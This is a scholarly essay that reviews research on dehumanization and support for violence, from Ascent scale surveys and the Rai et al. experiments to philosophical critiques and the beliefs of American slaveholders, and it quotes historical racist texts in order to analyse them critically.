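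The link did hold in three other samples after researchers added a control. Among Britons after the Woolwich murder, the control was prejudice, measured with six questions. Among Americans judging ISIS, it was the thermometer rating. After the Boston bombing, it was how threatening participants found Arabs, rather than how much they disliked them. The evidence suggests that the Ascent gap is connected to support for brutal policies in a way that dislike doesn't fully explain, though this connection doesn't appear in every sample.

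Subtle measures were usually weaker predictors than the Ascent scale, but they still had some predictive value. In Hungary, infrahumanization predicted all three attitudes to the treatment of Roma, even after controls for the Ascent gap and prejudice. In the Boston sample, people who attributed fewer human-nature traits to Arabs were more hostile on every measure. The York objection may apply to both results.

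### After the attacks in Boston and Woolwich

Two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013. Between 11 and 16 days later, about 345 Americans rated Arabs on the Ascent scale, and the average gap was 15.6 points. The gap was 10.8 points in two pilot samples about two months before the attack and 10.1 in samples taken about six months after it. Infrahumanization did not change significantly.

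The rise in the difference score was small compared with the differences between individuals, and it came more from higher ratings of Americans than from lower ratings of Arabs. Many people may have rated Americans higher out of solidarity with the victims, which would appear in the difference score as dehumanization of Arabs. But people who had suspected Islamic terrorism rated Arabs lower and did not rate Americans higher. By then, police had identified the bombers, who were brothers of Chechen descent, not Arabs.

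The three samples also consisted of different people. Those surveyed after the attack had earlier taken part in a separate experiment, in which some read about growing threats to American security and others read about the harm American policies did abroad. The results suggest that attacks can temporarily increase open dehumanization, but the evidence comes from a single event.

Two men who had converted to Islam murdered the soldier Lee Rigby in Woolwich, south-east London, on 22 May 2013. Two to five days later, 128 non-Muslim Britons rated Muslims an average of 21 points below British people. Kteily and colleagues sometimes write as though ratings changed after both attacks, but they had no British ratings from before the murder, so the gap may have been just as large then.

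The strongest result from Boston concerned revenge. Participants rated their agreement with a Twitter post that called for wiping every Muslim off the planet. Those whose gap was one standard deviation larger agreed about half a standard deviation more on average, after controlling for the subtle measures. But hardly anyone endorsed the post. Average agreement was 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and half a standard deviation was only about 0.6 of a point. The result mostly separates people who rejected the idea completely from those who rejected it less firmly and the few who agreed.

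### Both sides of the Gaza war

The 2015 studies all asked members of a dominant group about people with less power or status. In August 2014, Bruneau and Kteily examined whether the weaker side in a conflict would also dehumanize the stronger. They surveyed 521 Israelis through an online panel and 354 Palestinians in the West Bank, recruited by text message through an employment service. They asked how "evolved and civilized" the average member of each group was.

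Palestinians rated Israelis about as far below themselves as Israelis rated Palestinians. On average, each side put the other below the middle of the scale (45.0 for Israelis and 41.2 for Palestinians), closer to the ancestor on all fours than to the modern human. The slight difference between the two samples disappeared when the researchers did not adjust for age, politics and other characteristics. Neither sample was representative of its population, and about two-thirds of each had completed college.

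Participants in the Israeli survey answered several questions about violence, including whether it was justified to bomb Palestinian schools and hospitals as long as Hamas kept firing rockets. They were also asked to imagine that soldiers could save a wounded comrade only by firing a mortar shell into a crowded part of Gaza, and to give the largest number of civilian deaths they would accept, up to 1,000. Half chose 1,000, and a quarter chose 26 or fewer.

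Israelis with larger Ascent gaps supported more aggression (a moderate link, with a standardized coefficient of 0.24) and accepted more deaths (a weak link, 0.12). Both estimates controlled for conservatism, support for hierarchy, age, sex, education and how powerful participants thought each side was. But the researchers did not control for dislike. They measured hatred, hostility and anger, but treated them as possible results of dehumanization rather than as rival explanations. The Gaza study therefore doesn't show that Ascent ratings predict support for violence once hatred is taken into account.

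Palestinians answered different questions. Those with larger Ascent gaps had less hope of peace, less trust in Israelis and less compassion for Israelis who had suffered, and they were less willing to negotiate. The closest question to one about killing was a moral dilemma in which they could save either one Palestinian man or four Israeli children. Once the researchers controlled for politics and other factors, the gap did not predict their choice. The study gives good evidence that the weaker side in a war may dehumanize the stronger one just as openly, but much less evidence that this makes Palestinians more willing to see Israelis die.

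Israelis and Palestinians gave each other similar ratings but differed in their politics. Palestinians reported more hostile emotions and less hope than Israelis, yet they were more willing to negotiate. The comparison is imperfect because the Israelis were asked about talks with Mahmoud Abbas and with Hamas, whereas the Palestinians were asked about talks with Israel in general. Still, it suggests that people's readiness for peace depends on much besides how human they think the enemy is.

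### Metadehumanization

Each side in such a war may also be responding to a belief that the other sees it as less than human, which is called metadehumanization. Kteily, Bruneau and the psychologist Gordon Hodson argued in 2016 that this belief can start a cycle. People learn or assume that the other side sees them as animals, so they see it as less human in return and support harsher measures against it. The other side takes those measures as proof of contempt and reacts the same way. In experiments, Americans who had read that Arabs or Muslims saw Americans as less than human gave those groups lower ratings than other participants did.

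The cycle can begin with a mistake, because people respond to the contempt they think another group has for them, whether or not it exists. A single extremist's speech could start it if listeners think he speaks for his whole people.

The Gaza surveys are consistent with such a cycle but don't establish that it was under way. Each person answered only once, so researchers cannot tell whether either side was reacting to the other's opinion of it. Israelis and Palestinians might also have reached similar ratings independently, in response to rockets and air strikes. To observe the cycle, researchers would need to survey the same people on both sides several times and see whether beliefs about the enemy's contempt changed before ratings of the enemy did.

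### What a low rating means

Probably very few participants think that Arabs or Israelis belong to an earlier species. In *Denying Humanity*, a 2018 brain-imaging study, Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues say that people probably use the scale metaphorically, to call a group inferior in morality, civilization or mental ability. This judgment is still hostile, but it differs from the belief in a subhuman essence that David Livingstone Smith describes.

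In the survey on ISIS, Kteily and colleagues compared participants' Ascent gaps with their ratings of the group on seventeen descriptions. Participants with larger gaps saw its members as less "mature, responsible" (a correlation of −0.43) and less "rational and logical" (−0.41), but also as more "backward, primitive" (0.39), "savage, aggressive" (0.37) and "barbaric, cold-hearted" (0.36). Slider ratings therefore combine opinions about how well people think and how they behave. None of the descriptions covered the ability to feel pain or fear. A low Ascent rating suggests a low opinion of a group's agency, meaning its reasoning and self-control, but is little evidence of whether the rater thinks its members can experience suffering.

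This may explain why Palestinians gave such low ratings to a richer and technologically more advanced enemy. Bruneau and Kteily think the Palestinians were responding to what they saw as Israeli brutality. If so, perceived brutality partly explains the link between Ascent ratings and support for force, because someone who believes the enemy behaves savagely has a reason to support fighting it, whatever he thinks of its humanity. The word "civilized" in the Gaza question makes this reading more likely.

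Participants in the imaging study rated toddlers at only about 11 on a 20-point version of the scale, below Muslims (16.7) and homeless people (15.8). They seem to have understood "evolved" as something like "developed". They presumably didn't want to harm toddlers, so whether a low rating is dangerous probably depends on what accompanies it, such as fear or hatred. The regressions described above can't settle this because they don't test whether the Ascent gap matters more when dislike is strong.

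The imaging study tested whether judging a group's humanity differs from saying how much one dislikes it. Twenty-four adults lay in a scanner and rated ten groups, including surgeons, Muslims, homeless people, robots, puppies and rats. They rated each group on the Ascent scale, a feeling thermometer, and scales for how similar the group was to themselves and how varied its members were. The researchers then looked for brain areas whose activity rose or fell with each kind of rating.

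Activity in parts of the left frontal and parietal cortex increased as participants gave lower Ascent ratings, and it correlated more strongly with those ratings than with dislike. Activity in the posterior cingulate cortex correlated more strongly with liking than with Ascent ratings. Bruneau and colleagues concluded that judging how human a group is and judging how likable it is rely on different processes in the brain.

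The evidence for human groups is weaker than this summary suggests, because the list included animals. The two parietal areas responded more to animals than to people but did not respond differently to low-status and high-status people. The frontal area responded somewhat more to low-status people, but the difference fell short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.074). The study gives some reason to think that people treat the slider and the thermometer as different questions, but it cannot show which answer matters for violence.

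The 2018 study also bears on the weak response to homeless people that Harris and Fiske found in the medial prefrontal cortex. Activity in almost the same spot tracked how similar participants felt to a group, not how human they rated it. This result was not significant after correction for the number of brain areas tested, but it supports the suspicion that the weak response may reflect feeling distant from the person in the picture rather than failing to recognize that he has a mind.

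### Stated support and violent acts

Saying in a survey that torture is acceptable risks nothing and harms nobody, whereas people who kill or torture usually do so under orders, in a group, or in fear. Kelman's account of My Lai gave authorization and routine as much weight as dehumanization, and an online questionnaire reproduces neither authorization nor routine. The Ascent studies therefore can't show that people with large gaps in their ratings would kill more readily than others.

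Ratings on the Ascent scale are more informative about the public than about the soldiers and police who act in its name. Voters who accept torture or high civilian casualties make it easier for a government to permit them, even if those voters never hurt anyone. The ratings have fairly consistently predicted people's answers to questions about issues such as drone strikes, visas and the treatment of Roma.

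These correlations don't show whether seeing a group as less than human leads people to support violence against it, or whether supporting violence leads them to see the group that way. Participants gave their ratings and their opinions on policy at about the same time, and a person who already wants revenge has a motive to call the enemy savage. Bandura's theory of moral disengagement allows for this second possibility. Controlling for other variables, however many, cannot settle the question. Researchers need experiments in which they change how people see a victim and then observe what those people do.

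## Does dehumanization cause violence, or do perpetrators know that their victims are human?

Experiments suggest that overlooking a victim's mind can make people readier to harm him for gain. They give much less support to the idea that it makes people readier to punish him. The usual causal claim covers both cases and has three steps:

1. People feel an inhibition against seriously harming anyone they recognize as human.
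2. Seeing someone as less than human weakens or removes that inhibition.
3. People then do harm that they would otherwise have held back from.

Over (2019), in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, states the claim in much this form before arguing against it. She quotes David Livingstone Smith, who calls dehumanization "a psychological lubricant for the machinery of violence". In this metaphor, dehumanization makes violence easier but doesn't drive it. Someone who has lost the inhibition still needs a reason to do harm, such as profit, fear or an order. Smith also thinks that dehumanization helps motivate mass violence, which goes further than the three steps.

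### Overheard labels

In *Disinhibition of Aggression Through Diffusion of Responsibility and Dehumanization of Victims* (1975), Bandura, Underwood and Fromson reported the classic test. Male college students, in teams of three, supervised a group of decision-makers in another room and punished bad decisions with electric shocks, choosing the strength on a ten-point scale. Nobody actually received a shock. Before the task, the students overheard the experimenter and an assistant talking on an intercom. Some heard the assistant call the decision-makers perceptive and understanding, some heard him call them "an animalistic, rotten bunch", and the rest heard no description.

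The students punished the "animalistic" group about twice as severely as the praised one, and more severely than the group they had heard nothing about. Students who shared responsibility for the shocks with their team were also harsher than those who acted alone, but the labels had a larger effect.

Because the experimenters decided who heard which label, the labels must have caused the difference. But "animalistic, rotten" means both animal-like and bad, and a rotten person seems to deserve punishment whether or not he resembles an animal. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed another group with a label just as insulting but plainly human, such as "dishonest and arrogant".

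An experiment by Goff and colleagues raises the same difficulty. According to Over, participants who first saw ape-related words were more likely to condone police violence against a suspect, but only if he was African American. Webber (2014), in a doctoral thesis on dehumanization and killing, also thought that problems with the earlier findings left the causal link in doubt.

### Harm for money and harm as punishment

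Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, tried to distinguish denying that someone has a mind from insulting him. They defined dehumanization only as failing to think of someone as having a mind, so calling him a worm does not count. They measured it by asking whether victims could make plans, suffer pain, and feel love and compassion or anger and hatred.

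Rai and colleagues also distinguished instrumental violence, in which the perpetrator harms someone as a means to another goal, from moral violence, in which he thinks the victim deserves it. A person who wants to punish needs a victim who is to blame, can suffer, and can understand why he is suffering. The researchers therefore predicted that denying victims' minds would increase instrumental violence but not moral violence.

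In their first study, 187 people rated how much they approved of two practices and then rated the victims' minds. Some judged buying goods from sweatshops and experimenting on animals, while others judged executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers in war. The less mind participants attributed to sweatshop workers and laboratory animals, the more they approved of using them (a correlation of −0.39). For murderers and enemy soldiers, there was almost no correlation (−0.01). But the two pairs of practices differ in many ways besides motive, and part of the first correlation may only reflect attitudes to animals rather than people.

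The next study asked 101 people about military drone strikes. Some considered strikes that killed Iraqi civilians as a side effect, and others considered strikes that killed ISIS terrorists. Participants who attributed less mind to the civilians were more supportive of the strikes (a correlation of −0.34), especially if they thought the civilians less able to feel pain and other sensations (−0.44). For terrorists, the correlation was 0.11 and not significant. Participants thought terrorists much less capable of love and compassion than civilians, but those who thought so most strongly were no more supportive of killing them. Only about fifty people judged each kind of strike, so the study could have missed a weak correlation.

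To test whether dehumanization causes violence, Rai and colleagues asked 363 people to imagine that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some imagined doing it for $2 million. Others learned that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. In each case, half the participants read only that he was "a man", while the other half read that he was John, a 29-year-old with brown hair and brown eyes who was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. The table shows their average willingness to break his thumb.

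| Reason for harming him | "A man" | John | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 4.64 | 3.90 | 0.74 (*p* = 0.025) |
| His immoral behaviour | 4.04 | 4.13 | −0.09 (*p* = 0.807) |

The description had an effect of about a third of a standard deviation when people imagined doing it for money, but no significant effect when they imagined punishing him. This doesn't establish that the two effects differ. The direct test of that difference fell short of the usual threshold (*p* = 0.086), so the experiment's central finding is only suggestive.

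It's also debatable whether anyone in this experiment dehumanized the stranger, since the label "a man" is anonymous but still identifies him as human. The experiment is better evidence that personal details can protect people than that dehumanization endangers them. Recruiting women into prostitution also requires planning, so participants who read about it had already learned something about the stranger's mind. That could have reduced the effect of the description in the punishment condition.

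A fourth experiment, with 352 people, reversed the order. Participants who imagined harming a stranger for money then attributed less mind to him than people who read a similar story without imagining harm (3.91 against 4.46). Imagining harm as punishment had no such effect. The difference in the money condition was about 0.7 standard deviations, roughly twice the effect of the description in the thumb experiment. The two experiments measured different outcomes, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that harm may lead to mind denial at least as readily as mind denial leads to harm.

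Research on attitudes toward animals gives some further support to the causal claim. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* (2023) reports an experiment in which leading people to see animals as more capable of feeling reduced people's intention to harm animals for instrumental reasons. Some of the overall effects were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and part of the evidence consists of indirect effects through the animals' perceived capacity to feel.

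### Enemies and wrongdoers

The surveys that use the Ascent scale seem to contradict Rai and colleagues, because low ratings in them are linked to support for violence against people whom respondents probably think deserve it. In *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) combined 120 studies covering about 128,000 participants. Open denial of a group's humanity predicted support for violence even after they controlled for dislike, and the link was strongest when the target was a wartime enemy or someone who had broken moral norms. They also tried to separate dehumanization from dislike in an experiment with 753 Americans, and concluded that dehumanization can increase support for violence.

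The two sets of findings are compatible if they concern different beliefs. A person can put terrorists near the ape on the slider and still be sure they can plan, hate and suffer. Landry and colleagues think this kind of contempt makes enemies seem irredeemably depraved, so that killing them appears necessary or even righteous. If they are right, the violence doesn't depend on overlooking the enemy's mind.

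The dispute is partly about which beliefs count as dehumanization. Katrina Fincher and colleagues objected that Rai's definition was too narrow. Valdesolo, Graham and Rai answered in *Reply to Fincher et al* that a specific definition is an advantage, and that their critics hadn't disputed the findings. A narrow definition does make it easier to identify causes. Researchers who use the broader one should say whether they mean that people deny that victims have feelings or that people despise victims' character, because the remedies may differ.

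### The paradox of dehumanization

Perpetrators often call their victims vermin but treat them in ways that would make no sense with vermin. They stage trials, demand confessions, humiliate people in front of their families, and kill some in public as a warning to others. Philosophers call this the paradox of dehumanization, and several writers have used it to argue that perpetrators know their victims are human.

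The philosopher Kate Manne attacks the first step of the causal claim in *Humanism: A Critique* (2016). She thinks its defenders overestimate how much recognizing people as human inclines anyone to treat them decently. This recognition also makes some kinds of hostility possible, since only a human can be a rival, a usurper or a traitor. On her account, misogynists see women as "potentially dangerous and threatening in ways only a human being can ..." (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A man who resents a woman for taking a job he considers his own must believe she has ambitions.

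In *Questioning Dehumanization* (2010), Johannes Lang made a related argument about guards in Nazi camps. He thought they wanted power over another conscious person. A guard who makes a prisoner beg gets satisfaction from the prisoner's fear and awareness of being helpless, which a being with no inner life could not have.

In *The Root of All Cruelty?* (2017), the psychologist Paul Bloom argued that much cruelty depends on seeing the victim as a person. In his view, comparing people to vermin hurts them because they are human and know it. In later work, he complained that psychologists now apply the word "dehumanization" to almost any bad opinion of another group. He accepts that people sometimes think of others as less than human, but he thinks this is rarer than the literature implies.

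Perpetrators' actions are better evidence than their words of whether they see their victims as human. A propagandist may choose words like "traitor" and "louse" for effect without much thought about whether they are consistent, whereas a guard who devises a humiliation has to anticipate how the prisoner will feel. But the guard's cruelty doesn't show what everyone else involved believed. A clerk who arranges the transport of prisoners might never consider their feelings. Even within one camp, the people responsible for rape, starvation and forced labour may view their victims differently.

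### Over's seven challenges

Over combined these arguments with her doubts about the laboratory evidence. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2020) replied to each of her challenges in *Commentary on Over (2020)*. They thought that most of the challenges refuted an exaggerated claim, but that the last two exposed real gaps.

| Challenge | Over's example | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Groups also compare themselves to animals | American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on a flag | A group can ennoble itself with one animal and degrade its enemies with another |
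| 2. Hate speech uses words that fit only humans | A rat cannot be a criminal or a traitor | Researchers claim that victims seem similar to animals, not identical |
| 3. Associating two things doesn't mean thinking them alike | A rat can associate a grey square with food without trying to eat it | The association can still encourage contemptuous judgments |
| 4. People attribute some mental states to groups they hate | Nazi propaganda accused Jews of cunning and malice | Denying some mental states doesn't require denying all of them |
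| 5. They also attribute some uniquely human traits | Only humans are spiteful or disloyal | Someone can seem human in one respect and animal-like in another |
| 6. Groups may suffer because of their perceived humanity | Lynch mobs claimed to be punishing the guilty | Partly right: researchers had assumed, not tested, that recognizing a human mind brings moral concern |
| 7. Seeming less than human need not lead to harm | Parents cherish babies, who lack refinement and complex beliefs | Partly right: human mental traits may not be necessary for moral concern |

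The seventh challenge is a good objection to the idea that seeing people as less than fully human in any way puts them in danger. Over adds that a British charity for animals receives substantially more in donations than the country's best-known charity for the homeless. People think babies and dogs have strong feelings, even if they don't think them rational, so these examples don't contradict the narrower claim that people who seem unable to suffer are at greater risk. That claim also fits the drone study, in which people who doubted that civilians could feel pain were more likely to support strikes that killed them.

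Over explains animal metaphors differently. When a propagandist repeatedly pairs a group with lice, listeners come to dislike the group, just as they would if he paired it with crime. The metaphor also suggests how to treat the group, since comparing people to oxen implies that others may put them to work, while comparing them to cockroaches implies extermination. "Louse" is especially efficient because it presents people as dirty, threatening, low in status and all alike, while "enemy" conveys only the threat. Over points out that calling a group pandas would be odd but not very offensive, although pandas aren't human either.

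On this account, the speaker needn't believe that the group is subhuman. In their surveys, Landry and colleagues asked people who had rated a group as less than human whether they meant it literally, and many said they did. This seriously challenges the view that such language is always metaphorical, though a respondent who has just given an insulting rating may insist on it out of defiance.

Both sides have had trouble saying what evidence would prove them wrong. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues object that if calling people rats counts as proof that the speaker knows they are human, no insult could count as evidence of dehumanization. Over (2020), in *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, suspects that researchers have collected animal comparisons and ignored other descriptions. She suggests that they register a plan in advance and count every kind of description in a body of propaganda.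 That would show how common the comparisons are and whether "lice" and "traitors" appear in the same texts, but not what the writers believed.

### Human and subhuman at once

Smith answers the paradox by arguing that perpetrators hold contradictory beliefs. They come to believe through ideology and propaganda that their victims are subhuman, but they automatically see a human being when they look at a human face. This conflict makes the victim seem uncanny and, if he also appears threatening, monstrous. It explains how someone can call a person vermin and still try to shame him.

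In *The Dehumanization Debate*, a review of Smith's book *On Inhumanity*, Traldi (2021) argues that this answer undermines the theory it is meant to defend. Smith says that recognizing someone as human automatically inhibits us from killing them. If perpetrators never stop recognizing their victims as human, that inhibition should remain.

Smith can reply that the inhibition may weaken without disappearing, which he allows for. He suggests that Heinrich Himmler favoured gas chambers partly because they reduced the face-to-face encounters that might have made guards see their victims as human. But killing at a distance is probably easier whichever theory is right, so the example doesn't show that the guards also believed in a subhuman essence. The claim that perpetrators hold contradictory beliefs is also hard to test. If humiliation is evidence of one belief and indifference of the other,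 almost any treatment of the victims would fit the claim.

### Two concepts of humanity

Ben Phillips avoids the contradiction by treating "true" human as a moral concept. In his view, the Nazis knew that Jews were biologically human but denied that they were truly human because they thought them evil. Calling someone a traitor would then be a reason for denying that he is truly human, rather than a sign that the speaker accepts his humanity.

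This answers Manne's point about language well, but it changes the causal claim. On this account, the perpetrator may credit the victim with as much intelligence and feeling as anyone else. His conviction that the victim is evil overcomes his restraint, and that conviction might be enough to explain the violence. To find out whether the denial of "true" humanity adds anything, researchers would have to compare people who consider a group equally evil but disagree about whether its members are true humans.

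The philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter thinks that perpetrators often know their victims can suffer but don't treat that suffering as a reason to spare them. Her account fits a guard who enjoys causing pain less well than it fits an interrogator who uses pain to get information, because the prisoner's suffering is what the guard wants.

### Distance from an ideal

Nour Kteily and Alexander Landry suggest that people have an idea of the ideal human and judge others by how far they fall short of it. Some qualities count for more than others. As a simple illustration with invented numbers, suppose someone gives morality a weight of 0.7 and intelligence 0.3, and the ideal human scores 100 on both:

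distance = 0.7 × (100 − morality) + 0.3 × (100 − intelligence)

A clever villain who scores 20 for morality and 90 for intelligence is 59 points from the ideal. A kind but unintelligent person who scores 90 for morality and 20 for intelligence is 31 points away. Both seem less than fully human, although the perceiver recognizes human qualities in each. This removes the paradox, because people can dehumanize someone without denying all of that person's human qualities.

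We can predict little about how someone will behave from a single distance. Even if the villain and the kind person had the same score, the villain might provoke revenge, while the kind person might attract pity or exploitation. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues also think of humanity as a prototype with several dimensions, and they recommend testing separately whether a low judgment on each one reduces moral concern. They add that such a judgment should be called "dehumanization" only if it makes people reluctant to count someone as human. Otherwise, it would be simpler to say that people deny his emotions or his intelligence.

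### Whether anyone makes the claim

Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, accuse Over of attacking "an unrecognizable straw man". They say psychologists claim that people see outsiders as less human, not as literally non-human, and do not claim that dehumanization always leads to harm. They add that much of the research concerns other topics, such as forgiveness or contact between groups, and that the research on harm rarely draws causal conclusions.

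A cause doesn't have to produce its effect every time. Smoking causes lung cancer although it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it, so dehumanization can contribute to harm even if, as Over argues, it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Denying someone's mind may also sometimes make that person easier to hurt, even though people love their dogs and hate their human rivals.

But some scholars do make the claim. Smith holds that dehumanizers categorically deny their victims' humanity, and Bandura and his colleagues argued in 1975 that dehumanization removes inhibitions. Over also cites a chapter by Haslam and Stephen Loughnan called *How Dehumanization Promotes Harm*. Vaes and colleagues therefore defend much of the psychological research successfully, but leave the causal claim for others to defend. They also suggest that dehumanization sometimes justifies harm afterward. Over replies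 that if that were its only role, it would do little to explain why the harm happened.

### Exploitation and revenge

The causal claim is most plausible for exploitation. A factory owner who underpays his workers gains from their labour, not their misery, and would probably prefer not to think about it. If he believes they hardly mind their conditions, he has less reason to feel guilty or to improve those conditions. The same applies to killing for convenience, as when an army accepts civilian deaths because avoiding them would be expensive. In both cases the perpetrator already has a motive, and awareness of the victim's feelings is one of the few things that might restrain him.

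Neglect needs even less of a motive, because doing nothing is usually easier than helping. Someone who doesn't notice that a homeless man is lonely or frightened won't respond to that suffering. The experimental evidence for this is weaker than the reasoning. In a 2002 study that Over discusses, people said they would be more likely to answer an email if the sender began by expressing disappointment, an emotion supposedly unique to humans, than if he began by expressing anger. But as she points out, a disappointed stranger also sounds nicer than an angry one, which could explain the result.

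Humiliation is hard to explain if perpetrators don't see their victims as human. It works only if the victim understands what is happening and cares how others see him, so a perpetrator who thought him incapable of shame would expect it to fail. Perpetrators may still despise their victims or give their suffering no moral weight, but neither attitude requires them to doubt that the suffering is real.

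Dehumanization does not explain revenge well either. In the last experiment by Rai and colleagues, participants who imagined harming a stranger who seemed severely lacking in human qualities attributed more humanity to him if the harm was for his immoral behaviour, but not if it was for money. People who want to punish someone may therefore exaggerate how much he understands and intends. Describing the inner lives of sweatshop workers might make their customers less comfortable with cheap clothes, but Over warns that trying to prevent violence by asking people to think about an enemy's mind could backfire if they imagine malice there.

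## What did slaveholders believe about the minds of the people they enslaved?

American slaveholders often wrote that the people they enslaved reasoned like children and felt little pain or grief. But they also relied on enslaved people's skill, held them responsible for crimes, tried to stop them from learning to read, and feared their revenge, which suggests they knew these claims were false. Historians disagree about how to interpret the degrading descriptions. Some think owners recognized the minds they were exploiting, while others think that comparing people to animals helped sustain slavery.

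### Aristotle's natural slave

In *Politics*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature and benefit from having a master. He compared a slave to a living tool and remarked that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. His justification depends on the claim that the natural slave "has no deliberative faculty at all". Aristotle thought such a person could follow another person's reasoning but couldn't reason things out himself. He concluded that natural slaves do better when a master plans for them, much as tame animals are safer under human rule.

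In the terms psychologists now use, Aristotle denied slaves agency but did not question their experience. He wavered even on agency. He wrote that slaves "are men and share in rational principle", and he thought masters should admonish them and talk with them instead of only giving orders. A person who responds to admonition can presumably weigh reasons, which is most of deliberation.

Aristotle admitted that the people he considered slaves by nature are hard to identify, because bodies often don't match souls and nobody can see a soul. Some of his contemporaries argued that slavery rested on law and force alone. He reported that Greeks preferred to call only foreigners slaves. Sixteenth-century Spaniards applied his theory to Native Americans, and defenders of slavery in the United States later made similar claims about people of African descent.

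### The child and the beast

The historian George Fredrickson, in *The Black Image in the White Mind* (1971), found that Southerners who published defences of slavery before the Civil War portrayed enslaved people both as cheerful, affectionate children who could not look after themselves and as violent, lustful beasts. Writers combined the two images by claiming that Africans were savages by nature and that slavery had tamed them. The Virginian George Fitzhugh wrote in *Sociology for the South* (1854) that a black man was "but a grown up child" and that his master stood in the place of a parent.

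The images of enslaved people as children and as beasts both deny agency, because a young child can't plan his life and a beast can't control itself. They also protected slavery from contrary evidence. If an enslaved man seemed content, a planter could say that slavery suited him. If the man rebelled, the planter could switch from the child to the beast and say that he needed more of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar contrast in the work of David Livingstone Smith, who calls dehumanization "enfeebling" when the victims don't seem threatening and "demonizing" when they do.

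The image of black people as beasts became more prominent after emancipation. Davis (2014), in *The Problem of Slavery in the Age of Emancipation*, quotes the Georgia campaigner Rebecca Latimer Felton, who in 1897 demanded the lynching of black men to protect white women from "drunken, ravening human beasts".

Comparing enslaved people to children or animals did not imply that they felt less than their owners did. Children and animals cry out when someone hurts them, and a planter who sincerely thought of his slaves as children had a reason to be gentle. Writers who wanted to make light of slaves' suffering also had to claim that black people's grief was shallow or their nerves were dull.

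### Jefferson on grief

Thomas Jefferson enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime. In *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785), he judged black people equal to whites in memory, "much inferior" in reason, and "dull, tasteless, and anomalous" in imagination. He doubted that any of them could follow Euclid. He also thought their feelings were shallower, writing that their griefs were "transient" and their misfortunes "less felt, and sooner forgotten with them".

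Jefferson thought nature had given enslaved people as good a moral sense as whites. He blamed their thefts on slavery, and asked whether a slave might not fairly take a little from a man who had taken everything from him. He also called the idea of their natural inferiority "a suspicion only", though he had stated without qualification that their griefs were transient.

Two other remarks in the same chapter undermine that claim. Jefferson complained that dark skin was a veil that "covers all the emotions". If he couldn't read Black people's faces, he was badly placed to judge how much they felt. When he explained why freed slaves would have to leave Virginia, he cited "ten thousand recollections, by the blacks, of the injuries they have sustained". People who quickly forget their sorrows would not remember ten thousand injuries. He described their resentment as deep when he was discussing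 the danger to whites, even though he called their grief shallow when discussing their nature.

Many opponents of slavery also thought that enslaved people were mentally inferior. *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* describes writers who blamed this supposed inferiority on enslavement rather than nature. Some people then used the supposed damage as a reason not to free slaves immediately. Jefferson rejected enslavement as the explanation because Roman slaves, who were white, had excelled in art and science despite worse treatment. But he also noted that Romans often employed slaves as tutors to their children, while most Virginian slaves had spent their lives in the fields. His comparison therefore can't separate the effects of nature from those of education.

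### Cartwright's diseases

The Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright classified resistance to slavery as illness. His paper appeared in a New Orleans medical journal in May 1851, according to the Jim Crow Museum's *Drapetomania* (2005), and the Southern magazine *De Bow's Review* carried a version the same year. In *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race*, Cartwright claimed that a disease called "drapetomania" made slaves run away, and that another, "dysaesthesia aethiopica", made them break tools, injure livestock, cut up crops while hoeing, and "seem to be insensible to pain when subjected to punishment".

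Cartwright explained away escape and sabotage, which an owner might have seen as evidence that slaves had plans of their own. He wrote that the damage slaves did "appears as if intentional" but came mostly from a stupefied mind and insensitive nerves, which made a man "like an automaton or senseless machine". This denies both agency and experience, and it compares the man to a machine instead of an animal. Cartwright mentioned that overseers called this condition "rascality", so they evidently thought the slaves were doing the damage on purpose.

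His advice on preventing escapes also assumed that slaves had reasons for what they did, compared their present life with the alternatives, and could be frightened or placated. He thought they ran away both from owners who were cruel to them and from owners who treated them as equals. He advised owners to find out why slaves became sulky and remove the cause, and to whip them only if there was none. He recommended treating them "like children", with separate houses for families, enough food and a fire at night.

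He claimed that nearly all free black people without a white person to direct them had the second disease, which he called "the natural offspring of negro liberty". He was therefore presenting slavery as the treatment for an illness caused by freedom. UNC Libraries' *Etiology and Genetics* records that a Georgia medical journal reprinted his work in August 1854. He clearly had readers, but that doesn't show how many planters believed him, and the overseers' word for the disease is a reason for doubt.

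### Persons and property

Slave law required judges to treat the same human being as both a thing and a person. Jefferson reported a proposal to divide slaves among a dead owner's relatives "as other moveables", that is, like furniture or livestock. In the same chapter he boasted that Virginia required as much proof to convict a slave of murdering his master as to convict a free man.

James Madison described the double status of slaves as property and persons in *Federalist* No. 54 (1788), in an argument he attributed to an imaginary Southerner. The law seemed to class the slave with irrational animals because a master could sell him, but it also regarded him "as a moral person, not as a mere article of property" because a court could punish him for violence.

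In the North Carolina case of *State v. Mann* (1829), a judge defended extreme violence without denying the victim's mind. John Mann had hired an enslaved woman named Lydia from her owner. She ran off while he was punishing her, and when she would not stop, he shot and wounded her. A jury convicted him of battery, but the state's supreme court overturned the verdict.

Judge Thomas Ruffin, himself a slaveholder, allowed owners and hirers to use force because he assumed that slaves understood their situation and would resist it. A slave works so that someone else can enjoy the results, and Ruffin thought that even the most stupid person must know this. No appeal to duty or to personal happiness could therefore persuade a slave to obey. He argued that only a person with "no will of his own" would work on such terms, so the master's power "must be absolute, to render the submission of the slave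 perfect". Ruffin said that he felt the harshness of this rule as deeply as anyone.

The ruling did not allow owners to do anything they liked. Davis notes that state laws and courts made the murder of a slave punishable by death. But when the law recognized enslaved people as human, it often punished them without protecting them.

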